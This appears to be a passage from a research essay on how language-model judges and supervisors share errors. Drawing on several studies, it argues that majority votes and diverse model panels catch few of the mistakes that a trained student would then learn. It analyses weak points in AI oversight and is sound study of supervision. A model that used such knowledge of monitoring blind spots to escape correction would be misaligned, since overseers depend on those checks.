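In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine language models from seven families classify 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The models were released in 2024 and 2025. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct.

The average judge was wrong on 32.5% of the pairs. Nine independent judges with that error rate would all be right on about 3% of pairs and all wrong on practically none. The actual judges were all right on 29% and all wrong on 5.1%. So when the judges were either all right or all wrong, they were all wrong 15% of the time.

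Kohli summarises the overlap by dividing the number of judges, $k$, by $1+(k-1)\bar\phi$, the same factor that appeared earlier in the variance of a panel's vote. Here $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18, so the panel is worth about two independent judges. Its majority vote was right on 72.0% of pairs, about the same as the best single judge. Independent judges with the same error patterns would have reached 94%.

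The correlation is close to the 0.375 of the worked example, but the errors are distributed differently across judges. By Kohli's counts of how the votes split, about 16% of all errors were on pairs that all nine judges got wrong. Only about 5% were on pairs that a single judge got wrong. The remaining four fifths were on pairs that between two and eight judges got wrong.

A majority vote removes an error only if a minority of judges make it. Overall, voting lowered the error rate from the average judge's 32.5% to 28.0%, removing about a seventh of the errors, compared with half in the worked example. An invariance penalty would not lead a student to the right answer in the 28.0% of cases where most judges are wrong.

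#### Being wrong in the same way

Of the 51 pairs that all nine judges got wrong, they chose the same wrong label on 29 and split between the two wrong labels on 22. Comparing the judges' labels could therefore alert someone to a possible error only on the 22 pairs where they disagreed.

The errors are also skewed toward "contradiction". The panel wrongly chose that label on 26 of the 51 pairs, although it is correct for only 16.5% of all pairs. A student could reproduce many of these errors with a short rule, such as choosing "contradiction" when in doubt.

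Some of the 51 may not be errors, since 36 of them fall in the third of pairs on which people disagreed most and only 5 in the third on which they agreed most. But ambiguity explains little of the correlation. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges. On RewardBench, a test in which judges pick the better of two chatbot responses and each question has a fixed correct answer, they were equivalent to 1.99.

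Models in larger collections also tend to give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyzed the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 71 models, the figures were 60% and 33%. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

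#### Why correlation between pairs is not enough

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, directly measured how often 67 models all fail on the same problem. All of them were wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%. Because the count is small, the 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. The best model was wrong on 16.4% of the problems, so on about a third of its errors no other model had the right answer.

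Chen also proved that with three or more models, the correlations between pairs do not determine how often all of them fail. The worked example can be rearranged to show this. Each supervisor is wrong on 20 inputs, and any two are wrong together only on the 10 that all three get wrong. Suppose instead that exactly two supervisors are wrong on each of 30 inputs, with 10 inputs for each pair. Each supervisor is still wrong on 20 inputs, and any two are still wrong together on 10, but all three are never wrong at once. The majority vote is now wrong on 30 inputs instead of 10. So even when all the supervisors rarely fail together, a student that learns what most of them believe can still often be wrong.

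### Whether better models share more of their errors

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) compared 130 models on two multiple-choice benchmarks. Their measure of similarity is 0 when two models agree as often as independent models of the same accuracy would, and higher when they agree more. They compared each model only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, to avoid counting closely related models. The mistakes of more accurate models were more alike. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern after controlling for company and architecture.

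This doesn't mean that better supervisors make more shared errors in total. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard identity for the chance that two models are both wrong:

$$P(\text{both wrong})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' error rates and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Two supervisors that are each wrong 20% of the time, with a correlation of 0.3, are both wrong on 8.8% of inputs, which is 44% of each one's errors. If the error rates fall to 5% and the correlation rises to 0.5, they are both wrong on 2.6% of inputs, but that is 53% of each one's errors. The student then has fewer shared errors to learn, and removing individual quirks fixes a smaller part of what is wrong.

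Goel and colleagues ran weak-to-strong training on 15 language tasks with 12 pairs of models and found that students improved more when their errors before training were less similar to the supervisor's. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after adjusting for the gap in accuracy between the two models.

They also trained each student on correct labels to measure what it could do. On questions that this version got right and the supervisor got wrong, the version trained on the supervisor's labels was right 71.9% of the time. A student's prior knowledge can therefore overcome many wrong labels, but it cannot correct an error that the student already makes. Each student had only one supervisor, so the experiment does not show what happens when several supervisors make the same mistake.

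### Errors that people share

People who label simple pictures mostly make errors that other labellers don't share. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected three labels from online workers for each of 50,000 tiny photographs with known contents, such as a truck or a frog. About 18% of the labels were wrong. All three workers gave the same label for 60.3% of the images and the correct label for 59.8%, so they all made the same error on about 0.5%.

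The published totals also imply that between 53% and 64% of the errors were on pictures that only one of the three workers mislabeled. A majority vote among the three cut the error rate by about half, to 9%, while nine models' votes in Kohli's test removed a seventh of the error. The tasks differ, and mistakes on 32-by-32-pixel pictures are more likely to come from slips of attention or eyesight than from false beliefs.

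Experts' errors overlap somewhat more than chance would predict. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) tested examiners on prints whose true sources were known. The 72 examiners they retested had wrongly ruled out a match in 8.8% of comparisons of matching prints. Ulery and colleagues estimate that a second examiner would repeat 19% of those errors, about twice the base rate. Examiners also declared six false matches, none of which another examiner repeated.

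Medical practices that a whole profession accepted until trials overturned them are a closer parallel to shared belief. Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019), in *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, examined 3,017 trials, of which 1,644 tested an established practice. In 396 of these (24%), the practice proved no better than earlier or less intensive care.

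National guidelines, for example, recommended thigh-length compression stockings after a stroke to prevent blood clots. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. Before the trial, a trainer who asked several doctors whether the stockings worked might well have received the same wrong answer from each.

The 24% shows that experts can agree on a wrong answer for years, even when anyone who ran the trial could have found the correct one. It is not an estimate of how much of medicine is wrong, because researchers have more reason to test practices they doubt, and leading journals may favour surprising results. It also can't be compared with the models' 5.1%, because it is a share of practices rather than of individual doctors' answers.

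### Why the rates may not carry over

All these measurements need correct answers to check supervisors against, because comparing supervisors with each other cannot reveal an error they share. The answer key can contain such an error too. In Kohli's test, a judge who repeated a misconception counted as right if most of the hundred people held it.

The rate of shared error also changes with the form of the question. Chen gave a group of models 79 graduate-level science questions, both with and without multiple-choice options. With the options, the models were never all wrong on the same question. Without them, they were all wrong on 10 questions (12.7%). When many models choose among a few options, one may be right by luck. A panel of five models graded the free answers, so shared grading errors may also have affected the result. If removing the options can change the rate this much, a trainer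 has little basis for applying a rate from checkable questions to questions that nobody can check.

Methods for finding shared errors also work less well on new material. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to pick out false claims from those that two models both accepted. Given one false and one true claim from data like its training data, the detector ranked the false one as more suspect about 82% of the time. On unfamiliar datasets, this fell to between 64% and 66%, compared with 50% for guessing.

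Gorbett and colleagues found one kind of shared error that can be detected without an answer key. If two models both accept that 61 is less than 72 and also that 61 is greater than 72, they share an error, whichever claim is false. On three datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both endorsed were false, but such contradictions could prove only 2% to 11% false. If both models reject the true claim and accept the false one, their answers look the same as those of two models that are both right. Gorbett and colleagues proved that unlabelled answers alone cannot establish a higher minimum for shared error.

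### Which supervisors to choose

Choosing models from different families did little to reduce how often both accepted a false claim in a study by Gorbett and colleagues. The study tested 15 open models on true and false claims, using probes to read each model's verdict. With one type of probe, the error correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family, but both models accepted a false claim 8.9% of the time across families and 9.8% within them. With another type of probe, the joint error rate was slightly higher across families, at 8.9% against 8.4%. Correlation accounts for only about half of these joint errors, and the rest comes from the models' individual error rates. The joint error rate for particular pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so it is better to measure a pair's overlap than to infer it from who made the models.

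Kohli's results point the same way. The three pairs of judges with the most similar errors all came from different families. Kohli also tried several changes to the panel:

| Panel | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|
| All nine judges | 2.18 |
| Average panel of seven | 2.09 |
| Best judge from each of the seven families | 1.93 |
| All nine, with a reworded prompt | 2.17 |
| All nine, with more random sampling | 2.17 |
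| All nine, reasoning step by step before answering | 1.94 |

Choosing the best judge in each family made the panel less diverse than an average panel of the same size, because the best judges failed on the same hard items. Step-by-step reasoning also made the judges' errors more alike.

There is less evidence on training data. Gorbett and colleagues fitted the two probes in a pair on separate data, and the rate at which both accepted a false claim did not change. But only the probes' data differed, and the underlying models kept the same pretraining. None of these studies isolated the effect of different pretraining data. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues suggests that a different architecture may not be enough to make errors diverge.

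Combining people with models looks more promising. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared physicians with five language models on 2,133 written medical cases. Two models that both got a case wrong were more likely to have put the same wrong diagnosis first than a model and a physician who both got it wrong. When a model left the right diagnosis out of its five suggestions, a single physician included it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model, and a group of five physicians in 55% to 65%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and physicians may add less to newer ones.

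The physicians and the models read the same case descriptions, so this experiment does not test the effect of giving supervisors different evidence. The other comparisons of supervisors here do not test it either. The main support for giving supervisors different evidence is Dietrich and List's jury argument. Medicine provides some indirect support, because randomised trials overturned practices that doctors had agreed on.
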